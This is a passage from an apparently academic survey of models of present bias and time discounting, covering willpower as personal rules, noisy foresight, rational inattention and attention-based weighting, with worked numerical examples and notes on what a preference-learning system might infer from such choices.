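The bigger disagreement is about what willpower is. Ainslie describes it as a bargain among successive selves, which he calls a personal rule. People keep the bargain by treating each choice as a precedent for similar ones. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso, in which an angel promises a smoker who wants to quit that they will be free of the habit from tomorrow, even if they smoke today. The smoker then seems to have little reason to refuse a last cigarette. They also seem to have little reason to refuse one if the angel says instead that they will never manage to quit. Ainslie concludes that people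 resist because of what giving in would lead them to expect of themselves. The experimental evidence is limited. In one study, students making weekly choices waited for the larger reward more often when someone had suggested that their current choice predicted later ones, but Ainslie accepts that this result is not definitive.

Personal rules are most vulnerable to excuses. Someone with a rule to write every night would most like to watch a film tonight and write every night from tomorrow, if they can believe they will. A son's piano recital is a good excuse because it is rare, but nieces' and nephews' football matches happen too often to be one. Rules hold best when they have a bright line, such as the one between drinking and not drinking at all. Ainslie notes that about half of alcoholics manage to stop but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison is suggestive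 at most, because drinking and overeating differ in many other ways.

Few bright lines separate procrastination from reasonable delay, because everyone has to put off most of what they could do today. A person with a rule to work on Tuesday evening can answer emails, tidy the desk and look up one more reference without breaking the rule. A stricter rule can backfire, because the person may follow it too literally or spend far too long on one paragraph.

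It is not clear whether a personal rule spares a person the effort of resisting temptation or only changes when they make it. Ainslie later distinguished suppressing an urge, which takes effort, from resolve, which need not. Massin and Gauchot (2021) reply in *Resolve is always effortful* that the apparently effortless cases are habits, which people formed through earlier effort.

### Should a learner count the cost of resisting?

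There is a good case that only u describes what the person values. They don't want the film's pull, and would pay to be rid of it. Resisting it is like writing the report with a headache. The headache doesn't make them value the report any less, but it still hurts, and anyone planning their evening should take it into account. We can use u to say which outcomes are good for the person, and the full menu value U to say which situations are good for them to be in.

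The difference matters when the film's v is 5. Watching it is worth 0, and writing with the film out of reach is worth 3. Writing with the film at hand is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so a person who forced themselves to write would be worse off than if they had given in. A value learner that recovered only u would score both ways of writing at 3, so it would have no reason to move the film out of reach.

Such a learner would also recommend doing too much. Suppose three chores are worth 4 each, doing each one means resisting a temptation of strength 1, and an evening's restraint reduces welfare by the square of the total temptation resisted.

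| Chores done | Total u | Cost of resisting | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

A learner given only u would schedule all three chores, although two would be better for the person. The person might well abandon the three-chore plan partway through. The commentary *Willpower is overrated* cites research in which people who tried to resist everyday temptations succeeded less than half the time.

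The timing of the learner's offer to put the film out of reach also matters. On Monday the person gladly accepts. On Tuesday, with the film about to start, accepting requires resisting temptation, so they may refuse even though u has not changed. Even a refusal on Monday doesn't prove that they are free of temptation. In the model from *Commitment and Self-Control*, future pleasures can tempt people in advance, which can stop them from wanting commitment at all.

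If Ainslie is right, a learner could also do harm by being too lenient. One evening off does little harm by itself, but a learner that finds a plausible reason for one every week supplies the person with excuses and may weaken the rule that gets the other reports written.

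## Present bias from a noisy view of the future

In models of successive selves and of temptation, people know exactly what the film and the report are worth to them. But someone choosing between the two tonight can only imagine tomorrow's relief, and may not imagine it well. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are.

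Gabaix and Laibson (2022) turned this idea into a model in *Myopia and Discounting*. Laibson had earlier treated saving as a game between selves. The people in this model care about next year as much as about today, but they act as if they discounted the future hyperbolically. This is the cognitive form of the constraint reading, in which people are limited by how poorly they foresee the future.

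### How noise turns into discounting

Suppose someone is thinking about an event t days away, whose true value to them is u. They don't know u, but they know what events of this kind are usually like, and they can try to imagine this one.

1. Before imagining the event, they believe that u comes from a normal distribution with mean μ. This belief is their prior, and its variance shows how much such events differ in value.
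2. Imagining the event gives them a signal, s = u + ε. The error ε is zero on average, but its variance grows with the delay, because distant events are harder to imagine.
3. They combine the signal with the prior. Signals vary partly because events really differ and partly because of noise. The share that comes from real differences is D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance / prior variance). The best estimate moves from μ towards the signal by this share, which gives μ + D(t)(s − μ).
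4. Over many people, the errors cancel out and s averages u. The average estimate is therefore μ + D(t)(u − μ).

If μ is 0, the average estimate is D(t) × u, the true value multiplied by a factor that shrinks with delay. This is as-if discounting. If the noise variance also grows in proportion to the delay, its ratio to the prior variance is αt for some constant α, and D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k.

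For example, if the prior variance is 100 and each day of delay adds 10 to the noise variance, α is 0.1 per day. For an event five days away, the noise variance is 50, so two-thirds of the variance in signals comes from real differences in value. Someone who imagines a value of 14 should therefore expect about 9.3.

| Choice | Average estimate of the 10 | Average estimate of the 14 | Which looks better |
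| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 now or 14 in 5 days | 10 | 9.3 | The 10 |
| 10 in 30 days or 14 in 35 days | 2.5 | 3.1 | The 14 |

This is a preference reversal. On average, the 14 looks better until two and a half days before the 10 arrives.

Individual choices vary a lot around these averages. With the variances above, 54% of people would choose the 14 a month ahead, and 56% would take the 10 once it was immediate. Gabaix and Laibson's formula gives only a majority for the immediate 10 because people still have to imagine the 14 from five days away, although they write that everyone would take the 10 by then. So noise strong enough to produce this much discounting also makes people's choices very inconsistent.

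### Why these people don't want commitment

A person who switches to the 10 wants the same things as before and is no weaker-willed. They switch because they now see the 10 clearly, while their view of the 14 is still somewhat noisy.

An observer who knows the true values can predict the switch, but the person can't, because if they expected to value the 10 more highly later, they would already value it more highly now. They also expect to know more later, and binding themselves to the 14 would stop them from using that information, so they wouldn't do it unless someone paid them.

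They behave like a naive person with present bias. Suppose someone sees tonight clearly but sees every later evening with the same amount of noise, whose variance is 3/7 of the prior variance. Then D is 0.7 at every future date, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. On average, they therefore put the report off tonight and plan to write it tomorrow.

It is harder to see why this would go on for weeks. For choices over many periods, Gabaix and Laibson assume that people act as if they won't learn anything new by imagining the future again later. But someone who watched the same plan fail every evening would have good reason to suspect they were underrating the relief.

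Gabaix and Laibson think their model may explain why markets sell so few products purely as commitment devices. They mention personal trainers and website blockers as exceptions, and note that people in most experiments will pay little or nothing for commitment. Naive present bias also predicts this low demand, so the evidence doesn't favour noise in particular. The model also can't explain why the dieters in Raio and Glimcher's experiment bid money to have a tempting food replaced.

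### Potholes and trips to Philadelphia

So far the typical event has been worth nothing either way. Gabaix and Laibson also describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Steering around it would cost the driver 2. Most potholes are small, so the prior has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, but potholes are hard to judge from far away, so the noise variance is 9. This pothole would actually do 4 units of damage. Since D is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, the average estimate is

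−1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3

The driver therefore usually stays on course and loses 4 instead of 2. Only about 1% of drivers would get a signal bad enough to make them steer away. Nobody would conclude that the others didn't care about the damage because it was in the future. They also reasoned correctly, since most potholes that look like this from a distance are not worth avoiding.

When the typical event is pleasant, distance can make an event look better than it is. Suppose trips to Philadelphia are worth 1 on average, and α is again 0.1 per day.

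| Delay | Great trip (worth 3) | Modest trip (worth 0.5) | Bad trip (worth −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 days | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 90 days | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The great trip loses value with distance, as in ordinary discounting. The modest trip gains value, which Gabaix and Laibson call anti-discounting. Even the bad trip looks worth taking when it is more than ten days away, so someone might accept an invitation in October and dread it by January.

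The model therefore produces ordinary discounting only if the prior is close to zero or events are more extreme than the prior. Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to expect a prior near zero: good and bad events are both common, even pleasant events use up time that people could spend on something else, and people may judge an event by how much it differs from what they expected. These reasons are plausible, but a person probably has different priors about parties and dentist visits.

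With a prior of zero, future losses should also look smaller than they are, so people should want to postpone them. Chen (2021) tested this in an honours thesis, *Cognitive Load and Discounting*, with 200 people recruited online. They chose between gaining $2 now and gaining between $1.25 and $3 in a month, and made similar choices about losses. While choosing, one group had to keep a harder puzzle in mind than the other. Both groups chose the immediate option more often for gains than for losses. This fits the model, but anyone who discounts the future would also take gains early and losses late.

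The more specific prediction was that the harder puzzle would make people's view of the future noisier, so they would take gains even sooner and put losses off even more. The group with the harder puzzle did take gains sooner, but Chen did not find the predicted effect for losses.

### The misled analyst

Now suppose an analyst knows how often people choose each of many earlier and later rewards. The analyst thinks that people really do discount the future, and that their choices also vary at random. Gabaix and Laibson prove that this "confused social scientist" will estimate a discount function exactly equal to D(t), even though nobody in the data discounts anything. (If people see even immediate events with some noise, the analyst recovers D(t)/D(0).)

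In the noise model with μ = 0, the probability that someone takes the earlier reward depends on

[D(t) × earlier value − D(t + τ) × later value] / Σ

where τ is the extra wait and Σ measures how much the noise scatters the comparison. The analyst's formula has the same form, with real discount weights in place of D and ordinary randomness in place of Σ. It therefore fits perfectly when those weights equal D(t). The proof also shows that no other weights fit, provided that the data include at least two different rewards at each date and some choices between immediate lotteries, which reveal how much people value each reward. More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident.

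A value learner that assumes the person really discounts the future would make the same mistake. In the example with α = 0.1, it would conclude that the person cares two-thirds as much about pleasures five days away as about pleasures today. In fact they care about both equally, and would choose the 14 if they could see it clearly.

The amount of randomness offers one clue. The analyst lets it take any value for each pair of dates, but in the noise model randomness and discounting have the same source, so they should be correlated. Consistent with this, *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) found that hyperbolic discounting was strongly associated with inconsistent choices.

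Gabaix and Laibson also argue that experience leaves a real time preference unchanged, though it may teach a present-biased person to want commitment, as when a 50-year-old who plays too much computer chess realises that he needs to delete the app. Someone with a noisy view of the future should instead discount less as they gain experience or think for longer, and should never come to want commitment.

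Some of the evidence they cite fits this. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little when a similar task resembled foraging. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys and children became more impatient when each token stood for several rewards instead of one, but adults, who have more practice with symbols, did not. Bisin and Hyndman found that people procrastinate less as they gain experience with a task, although practice might also make the task less unpleasant.

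Gabaix and Laibson also cite Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment with cake and fruit salad, because remembering digits might leave people less able to think about the consequences of eating cake. But the digits made little difference to people who chose from photographs, and a noisier view of the future should have affected them too, so this result fits a willpower explanation better.

### Should anyone respect this kind of discounting?

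Gabaix and Laibson conclude that discounting of this kind "does not have normative import". It would vanish if people were fully informed, so it gives no reason to treat their future pleasures as less important. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the model's assumption that people care equally about every date.

They cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer as an example of how better foresight can change behaviour. Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, and this raised labour supply by four percentage points in the following year. The result shows that information matters, but the workers may have misunderstood the rules before, which would be an error rather than noise.

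Even if the claim is right, a value learner shouldn't simply undo the discounting, because anyone who has only a noisy signal should move their estimate towards the prior. If the learner can predict a later event better than the person can, it should use its own prediction or pass it on. But sometimes the learner will know less than the person, and then it would have to rely on the prior even more than the person does. Gabaix and Laibson point out, for example, that people may predict which pizza they will want better than experts can.

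The shape of the discounting also depends on how the noise grows with delay.

| Noise variance | As-if discounting |
| --- | --- |
| Grows in proportion to the delay | Hyperbolic |
| Zero now, the same at every later date | Quasi-hyperbolic, with δ = 1 |
| Equals the prior variance times (1/δ^t − 1) | Exponential |

Gabaix and Laibson call the assumption needed for exponential discounting "heroic". They show that the discount rate falls with delay whenever the noise variance grows linearly or levels off. Declining impatience is therefore likely if their general approach is right, but they do not measure the noise.

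In another version of the model, people picture only some of an event's details. If an event has N details and the person pictures n of them, D is n/N. Suppose an event has ten details, the person can spend 100 steps of thought on it, and picturing each detail takes one step per day of delay. They can picture all ten details from 10 days away, five from 20 days and two from 50 days, so D falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.2.

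There is some evidence that people expect uncertainty to grow with delay. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023) taught 47 people how the prices of two imaginary products behaved. One product's underlying price stayed at £25 and the other's drifted at random. Participants then gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain a future price. Their ranges widened with delay, and widened slightly even for the product whose underlying price they knew was constant. They also discounted future sales of the drifting product more steeply.

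But in this experiment the uncertainty came from the market, not from participants' own imagination. Story and colleagues also explain the discounting by a dislike of risk, which Gabaix and Laibson's explanation does not require. In a later online version, participants still discounted volatile products more, although their ranges did not widen significantly faster for the most volatile product than for the stable one.

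The noise might also be in how people perceive the length of a delay, rather than in how they perceive value. Vieider derives present bias from this kind of noise in *Noisy coding of time and reward discounting*. In that model, once both rewards are in the future, discounting no longer depends on how far off the earlier one is. If so, a learner that described the later reward more vividly might not be addressing the source of the bias.

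People may have both noisy estimates of the future and a real preference for the present. Gabaix and Laibson stress this, although they leave other kinds of discounting out of their model to study the effect of noise by itself. If someone really gives the future a weight of 0.9 and noise shrinks their estimates by a further factor of 0.78, their choices will look like a β of about 0.7. Better information would remove only the effect of noise.

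### Why people are more patient about larger rewards

People usually discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. In an example from *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, someone who is indifferent between $60 today and $120 in a year is likely to prefer $1,200 in a year to $600 today. Researchers have found the effect with real and hypothetical rewards.

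Neither the usual discounting formulas nor noise that depends only on delay predicts this if we apply them directly to amounts of money. They would halve the $1,200 just as they halve the $120.

Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, suggest that people can reduce the noise by thinking harder, and that they do so when more is at stake. They measure how much a person's signal reveals about the true value by its information rate:

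R = ½ ln(1 + prior variance / noise variance)

They then assume that this rate rises with the size of the reward, r, and falls with the delay:

R = ½ ln(1 + br/t)

Here b measures how strongly the person's effort responds to the reward. Setting the two expressions equal gives a noise variance equal to the prior variance times t/(br). The noise variance still grows in proportion to the delay, so the discounting is still hyperbolic. But k is now 1/(br), so a reward ten times as large has a tenth of the discount rate.

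In the example, the person is indifferent between $60 now and $120 in a year, so k is 1 per year. For $1,200, k is then 0.1, and the later reward counts as 1,200/1.1, or about $1,091. This is far more than $600, so the person waits.

Gershman and Bhui derive how much noise goes with a given information rate, but they assume the formula that ties that rate to the reward. The formula captures the idea that large rewards justify more thought and distant rewards require more. The model also predicts that choices about larger rewards should be less random, as long as the delay is not too long.

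They first checked these predictions against data from Ballard and colleagues, who asked 1,382 people to each consider one hypothetical immediate reward of between $20 and $2,000 and say how much they would need in a month to be equally happy. Some also had to justify their answer in two or three sentences. As the model predicts, people who justified their answers discounted less, especially when the reward was small. Bhui suggests in *Glimpsing the future* that people already think hard about sums like $2,000, so having to justify their answer adds little.

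Discount rates also varied less when rewards were large or people had to justify their answers. This is weaker evidence about noise, because each person faced only one condition, so the variation is between people, who may have different preferences. That variation would also tend to shrink as the average discount rate approached zero.

The second reanalysis is a better test. Chávez and colleagues had asked 1,284 Mexican students to make the same 27 hypothetical choices between a smaller amount now and a larger one later. Gershman and Bhui compared seven models, including quasi-hyperbolic discounting, ordinary hyperbolic discounting, and three hyperbolic models in which discounting could depend on the size of the reward. Their full model, in which the same noise determines both discounting and the randomness of choices, did best. After allowing for chance, the probability that it was the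 best description of more students than any other model was above 0.99. It had two adjustable parameters per student, while the others had three to five.

They then ran a new online experiment in which 221 people made hypothetical choices between $1 and a larger amount one to six months away. The larger amounts averaged about $5 in both groups, but varied much more in one group than in the other. As the model predicted, more varied rewards weakened the link between reward size and randomness, but left the link between reward size and discounting unchanged.

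The second result is also some evidence against the original model with fixed noise. In that model, people used to more varied rewards have a larger prior variance, so they should trust their imagination more and discount less, but the fitted discounting did not differ between the groups. This counts against fixed noise only if people based their priors on the rewards in the experiment.

This time, the model comparison favored a hyperbolic model that let the data determine how quickly discounting and randomness fall as rewards get larger, with a probability of 0.61. So people behaved as the noise-based model predicts, but its exact equations did not fit as well as this more flexible model, which does not explain where the discounting comes from.

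The model does not explain choices about losses. It implies that a later loss should look better, but Gershman and Bhui acknowledge that people sometimes prefer to get a loss over with, perhaps because they dread it. They also note that the magnitude effect reverses for losses.

The magnitude effect for gains has other possible explanations. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, someone who maximised their reward per unit of time would also appear to discount large rewards less. Alternatively, people may compare the absolute difference between two amounts, so that a gap of $600 looks more worth waiting for than a gap of $60. Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori (2022), in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, found that the effect was weaker when they expressed the difference as a percentage. The wording doesn't change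 how much is at stake, so mental effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

If effort does matter, someone who gives little thought to a $20 choice may be acting sensibly, because thinking harder could take more effort than a better choice is worth. A learner that made them justify every small purchase might make them more patient but leave them worse off. It would do better to describe to them what the later reward would be like.

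The learner would also need to avoid applying discount rates from small choices to large ones. By the formula k = 1/(br), someone's discount rate for $20 is a thousand times their rate for $20,000. A learner that estimated the rate from their lunch spending would conclude that the person hardly cares about their pension.

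## Present bias from limited attention

If a payoff counts for more while a person thinks about it, limited attention can produce discounting even when the person knows every payoff. Someone can know exactly how much relief a finished report will bring tomorrow and still give it little weight tonight because they aren't thinking about it. In noise models, by contrast, people underrate a distant reward because they can't picture it clearly.

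### Paying to care about tomorrow

Noor and Takeoka (2022), in *Optimal Discounting*, treat patience as something people produce with mental effort. To care about a later date, the person has to put themselves in the position of their future self, and this has a cost. They choose a weight D(t) between 0 and 1 for each future date t so as to maximise

Sum over future dates of [D(t) × u(t) − cost of D(t)]

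Here u(t) is the utility the person will get on date t. The cost rises ever more steeply as the weight increases, and it is higher for later dates. The person values the option at today's utility plus the weighted sum of later utilities. Today's utility counts in full because the person doesn't have to imagine it.

For example, suppose giving tomorrow a weight of D costs 10D². For a reward of 13, the best weight is 13/20 = 0.65, because any further weight would cost more than it adds. Suppose also that the costs for days 30 and 31 are 20D² and 21D².

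| Choice | Weight and value of the 10 | Weight and value of the 13 | Which looks better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 today or 13 tomorrow | 1, so 10 | 0.65, so 8.5 | The 10 |
| 10 in 30 days or 13 in 31 days | 0.25, so 2.5 | 0.31, so 4.0 | The 13 |

This is a preference reversal, and it happens only because the immediate reward requires no effort. A larger reward justifies more effort. If tomorrow's reward were 16 instead of 13, its weight would be 0.8 and its value 12.8, so the person would wait. The model therefore also produces the magnitude effect, which Gershman and Bhui explain by proposing that people imagine larger rewards more precisely.

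In Noor and Takeoka (2026), *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, the person has "a difficulty in caring about the future" but faces no uncertainty, so more information wouldn't help them, though imagining the future more vividly might. The paper cites work by Hershfield and colleagues, in which people saved more after seeing computer-generated images of their future selves, and Deck and Jahedi's finding that people become more impatient when they have to keep other things in mind. However, Ebert and Prelec found that mental load makes people less sensitive to how far away a reward is, so they can give more weight to very distant rewards. Noor and Takeoka acknowledge that their model would need a different kind of cost to explain this.

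### When future rewards compete

The 2026 paper adds a limit on the total effort a person can spend on one option. Suppose someone prefers $300 in two months to $100 today, and we add $200 next month to both options. Under this limit, the addition can change the choice, whereas in the usual discounting formulas it can't, because it adds the same value to both options. To keep the arithmetic simple, let utility equal dollars, and let the squares of the weights sum to at most 0.25.

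| | Later option | Sooner option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original choice | 0.5 × 300 = 150 | 100 |
| With $200 next month added | 0.28 × 200 + 0.42 × 300 = about 180 | 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 |

The person switches to the $100 because the $200 takes effort away from the $300 in the later option, while in the sooner option the $200 doesn't have to share effort with another payment.

The same competition can make people postpone work. Suppose someone enjoys a small pleasure in each period they don't work on a task, and would do the task at once if the deadline were close. A longer deadline gives them more small pleasures to look forward to, which compete with the reward for finishing, so they may put the task off. Noor and Takeoka point out that a quasi-hyperbolic person who starts at once under the short deadline would also do so under the long one. They cite Ariely and Wertenbroch's finding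 that students did worse with one final deadline than with several intermediate ones, though Ariely and Wertenbroch attributed this to poor self-control.

Facing many tasks can have a similar effect. The rewards expected from later tasks make today's reward harder to appreciate, so the person may alternate between working and doing nothing. If this is right, a value learner that showed someone their whole to-do list might make them less likely to start on it.

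In principle, a learner could detect such a limit from behaviour. In a supplement, Noor and Takeoka (2026) prove that if a saver's effort is limited, no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic saver with the same utility function can match that saver's behaviour at two different interest rates. A learner that fitted β and δ at one interest rate could therefore make wrong predictions at another.

### A fixed amount of attention

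In Noor and Takeoka's model, thinking about the future never takes weight away from today. In Wang (2026), *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, it does, because all periods share a fixed amount of attention. The weight on period t is

w_t = d_t exp(u_t/λ) / [sum over all periods j of d_j exp(u_j/λ)]

- u_t is the utility of the reward in period t.
- d_t is the default weight, which the person would start from before learning what the rewards are. Wang usually sets it to δ^t.
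- λ is the cost of moving attention away from the defaults. When λ is large, the weights stay close to them.

The weights add up to 1, and the value of the sequence is the sum of w_t × u_t. For example, take λ = 1, a reward of 1 today and a reward of 2 in the next period, and then add two periods in which nothing happens.

| Period | Utility | Default weight | Weight with two periods | Weight with four periods |
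| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | – | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.729 | – | 0.07 |

If larger rewards did not attract more attention, the first two weights would be 0.53 and 0.47. Because they do, the later period, which has the larger reward, gets most of the weight. The empty periods then take some attention from both rewards, which lowers the value of the sequence from 1.71 to 1.47 even though the person receives the same rewards.

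This also explains why waiting makes a single reward look smaller. A reward that arrives after T periods shares attention with T empty ones. If the person has no built-in impatience (δ = 1), the reward's weight is 1/(1 + T × exp(−u/λ)). This is the hyperbolic formula with k = exp(−u/λ), so k is smaller for larger rewards.

### Hidden zeros

People become more patient when they are told explicitly that taking money today means getting nothing later, which psychologists call the hidden-zero effect. In Wang's example, someone is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If we describe the first option as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", they prefer the £120. Adding "£0 today" to the description of the £120 makes no difference.

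Suppose λ and δ are both 1, and £100 and £120 have utilities of 5 and 5.5. The person's attention is split between the £120 and the 25 empty weeks before it, which reduces its weight to 0.91 and its value to 4.99. The £100 has a weight of 1 at first, because the person thinks only about today. Mentioning week 25 makes them consider the same empty weeks for the £100, and its value falls from 5 to 4.28. Mentioning that the £120 option pays nothing today has no effect, because the person was already thinking about the period before the £120 arrives.

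The explanation depends on how far ahead people look, which nobody can observe directly. If they stop at the last payment, the model implies that £10 now is worth the same as £10 now plus £10 in each of the next two months, because the weights add up to 1 in both cases. Wang avoids this by assuming that people also consider one or more empty periods after the last payment. This seems reasonable, but anyone fitting the model then has to choose how many to include. Attention also may not be the only cause of the hidden-zero effect, because other researchers have suggested that imagination plays a part.

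### When a delay makes people less patient

Adding the same delay to two rewards usually makes people more willing to wait for the later one. Wang's model predicts this whenever δ = 1. If δ is below 1, a person who starts out indifferent becomes less patient if the extra wait is too long for what the later reward adds:

W × ln(1/δ) > G + ln(R)

Here W is the number of extra periods the later reward takes, G is the difference between the two utilities after each is divided by λ, and R is the later utility divided by the sooner one. The condition holds when the rewards are nearly equal but one takes much longer to arrive. For example, let δ be 0.75 and let the rewards be worth 5 and 5.25.

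| Delays | Value of the sooner reward | Value of the later reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 4 periods | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| 6 and 9 periods | 4.45 | 4.17 |

The person would wait at first, but would no longer wait if both rewards were five periods further away. This happens because the default weights are higher for early periods, so the empty time before a distant reward takes a large share of attention.

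Sayman and Öncüler found that adding the same delay to both rewards sometimes makes people less patient, and that this happens more often when the original delays are short. Wang's condition concerns the gap between the delays and the difference between the rewards, so this finding doesn't test it directly.

### How plans fail

In this model, limited attention leads a person to break their plans only if they also carry over their earlier pattern of attention as a new default.

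Suppose λ is 10, and someone's plan gives tomorrow a utility of 2 and the day after a utility of 1. By default, tomorrow counts 0.9/0.81 = 1.11 times as much as the day after. Because tomorrow's utility is larger, attention raises this ratio to 1.23. If the person starts the next day with 1.23 as their default, attention raises it again, to 1.36. That day now counts for more than it did when they made the plan, so they want to spend more on it.

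If the default went back to 1.11 instead, the ratio would again be 1.23 and the plan would roughly hold. In one of Wang's simulations of this case, a person who planned to spend 24.76 in the next period spent 24.74. Wang proves that carrying over the weights leads to overspending if λ is high enough, but has no experiment showing that people carry them over.

### Attention without a fixed total

In Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing theory, large differences also attract attention, so a reward's weight grows with its size, but the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the later reward in the first example rose from 2 to 3, today's weight would fall from 0.29 to 0.13 in Wang's model but stay the same in focusing theory.

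In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's salience theory, people give more weight to whatever differs most from a reference point. One reward can draw attention from another, but adding a tiny reward at the end can also increase attention to the existing rewards, whereas in Wang's model it always reduces that attention.

Some evidence supports Wang's prediction. Scholten and Read considered people who are indifferent between £75 today and £100 in a year. Adding £3 in a year to the £75 made people more likely to choose the £100, although the £3 can only make the first option better. But such effects can't be universal, since almost anyone would take an extra £10 next month on top of £100 now.

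In Steiner, Stewart and Matějka's model of rational inattention, people can acquire only limited information at each step of a decision, so they may act without knowing exactly what each option offers. This is closer to the noise models than to Wang's model, in which a person knows every payoff and attention determines how much each one counts.

### What people look at and what they choose

In *Intertemporal Choices Are Causally Influenced by Fluctuations in Visual Attention*, Fisher (2021) tracked the eyes of 43 people as each made 216 choices between sooner and later payments. People who looked longer at the later amount were more patient, and people who looked longer at the earlier date were less patient. Differences in where people looked accounted for 40% to 53% of the differences in their patience.

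This doesn't show that looking changed their choices, because people may look more at whatever they already favour. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (2026) reanalysed data on food choices and found no support for two predictions of models in which attention multiplies an option's value during the decision.

Fisher therefore ran three more experiments, in which the display controlled how long people looked at each part of the choice.

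| What people looked at for longer | People | Patient choices | Patient choices when they looked longer at the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amounts (4 seconds) rather than dates (1 second) | 36 | 38.0 of 80 | 36.2 of 80 |
| The later payment (1.2 seconds) rather than the sooner one (0.3 seconds) | 31 | 16.8 of 40 | 15.2 of 40 |
| Prices (3 seconds) rather than waiting times (0.8 seconds) | 27 | 34.1 of 60 | 31.8 of 60 |

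The number of patient choices rose by 5%, 11% and 7%. The last experiment used imaginary purchases, such as a laptop that would be cheaper in a few months. It also tested whether people had taken in the details they saw only briefly. They could tell the choice they had just faced from a similar one 96% of the time, so they probably knew the payoffs and still weighed them differently.

These effects are much smaller than one might expect from the correlations. Fisher thinks some of the correlation may arise because people's preferences affect where they look, but also that people may have decided before the display finished, which would weaken the manipulation. The effects were larger among people who were neither very patient nor very impatient.

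The order in which people look at amounts and dates also affects their patience. In Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, people had to move a cursor over a box to see each amount or date. Among 193 people who could search freely, those who compared amount with amount and date with date were more patient than those who read one whole option at a time. A second experiment, with 207 people, encouraged one pattern or the other by adding a one-second delay before a box opened after a discouraged move. Reeck and colleagues estimated from their choices that $1,000 in a month was worth $820 today to people encouraged to compare and $725 to people encouraged to read whole options. Only 6 of the 207 guessed what the experiment had changed.

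This is good evidence that search order affects patience, but the direction may depend on the task. Fisher reports that Khaw and colleagues found the opposite relationship when people chose between pairs of delayed payments. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues studied a related factor, how soon people begin to process the amounts and the delays. They inferred this timing from mouse movements, found that it predicted differences in people's choices, and then tested for a causal effect in four further experiments.

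Most of the other evidence is correlational. Zhou, Li and Liu (2021), in *Visual attention and time preference reversals*, tracked the eyes of 60 and then 110 people, some of whom chose a sooner payment but put a higher price on the later one. Their gaze differed between choosing and pricing, which may help explain the inconsistency. Wang also classes several later studies as correlational: a 2025 eye-tracking study by Keidel, Murawski and Ettinger, which compared calendar dates with delays, and 2026 studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kang and Fisher.

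None of this confirms Wang's formula in particular. The formula has no term for the order in which people look, and most of the experiments offered single payments, so they can't show whether rewards in a sequence share a fixed amount of attention. Fisher's first study gives some reason to doubt the formula, because the later amount's share of looking time rose by only about 5 percentage points from the smallest amount on offer to the largest. Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, but Wang's model depends on large rewards attracting a good deal of it. The experiments also measured patience about money in general, so they don't show how much of the extra weight on the present comes from attention.

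### Does attention distort value or create it?

In some cases, it makes sense to treat the weights as distortions and u as what the person really values. One example is someone who forgets about tomorrow's relief because a film trailer is playing. They gain nothing from the lapse, and a learner could help by reminding them.

But people in these models choose their weights to make the option feel as valuable as possible, after allowing for the mental effort, rather than to be accurate. Wang suggests that they may do this because pleasant things are enjoyable to think about, or because they are curious and large rewards are more surprising. Someone who looks forward to a December holiday throughout October enjoys that month more. That enjoyment is part of what the holiday gives them, and a learner that corrected for the extra attention would leave it out.

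The weights may not be chosen at all. Wang shows that a simple model of neurons can produce nearly the same formula if connections strengthen when neurons fire together and their total strength stays fixed. In that case a large weight might reflect neither enjoyment nor a judgement about what matters, and the same choices fit this account as well as the others.

A learner also can't settle the matter by finding out what people choose when nothing directs their attention, because every way of presenting a choice directs it somehow. In Reeck and colleagues' experiment, we have no obvious reason to treat either $820 or $725 as the true value of the later $1,000 and the other as a mistake. A learner faces the same problem whenever it presents options itself. If it always puts the benefits of finishing the report first, the person may well become more patient, but the learner can't use that patience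 as evidence of what they wanted all along.

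## Impatience as a response to risk, lost time and resource shocks

Someone who sees the future clearly and gives it their full attention may still be right to take a smaller reward today, because the later reward might never arrive or waiting for it might stop them from earning something else. Choosing the smaller reward for either reason is another form of as-if discounting.

### Rewards that may vanish

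If a promised reward has the same small chance of vanishing each day, perhaps because the debtor may default, the probability that it survives t days is e^(−λt), where λ, the hazard rate, is the risk per day. Someone who maximises their expected reward will therefore discount exponentially.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered a person who doesn't know λ. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, this person should average the survival probability over every hazard rate they think possible. Suppose their beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that they think low rates more likely than high ones. The average is

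∫ from 0 to ∞ of (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

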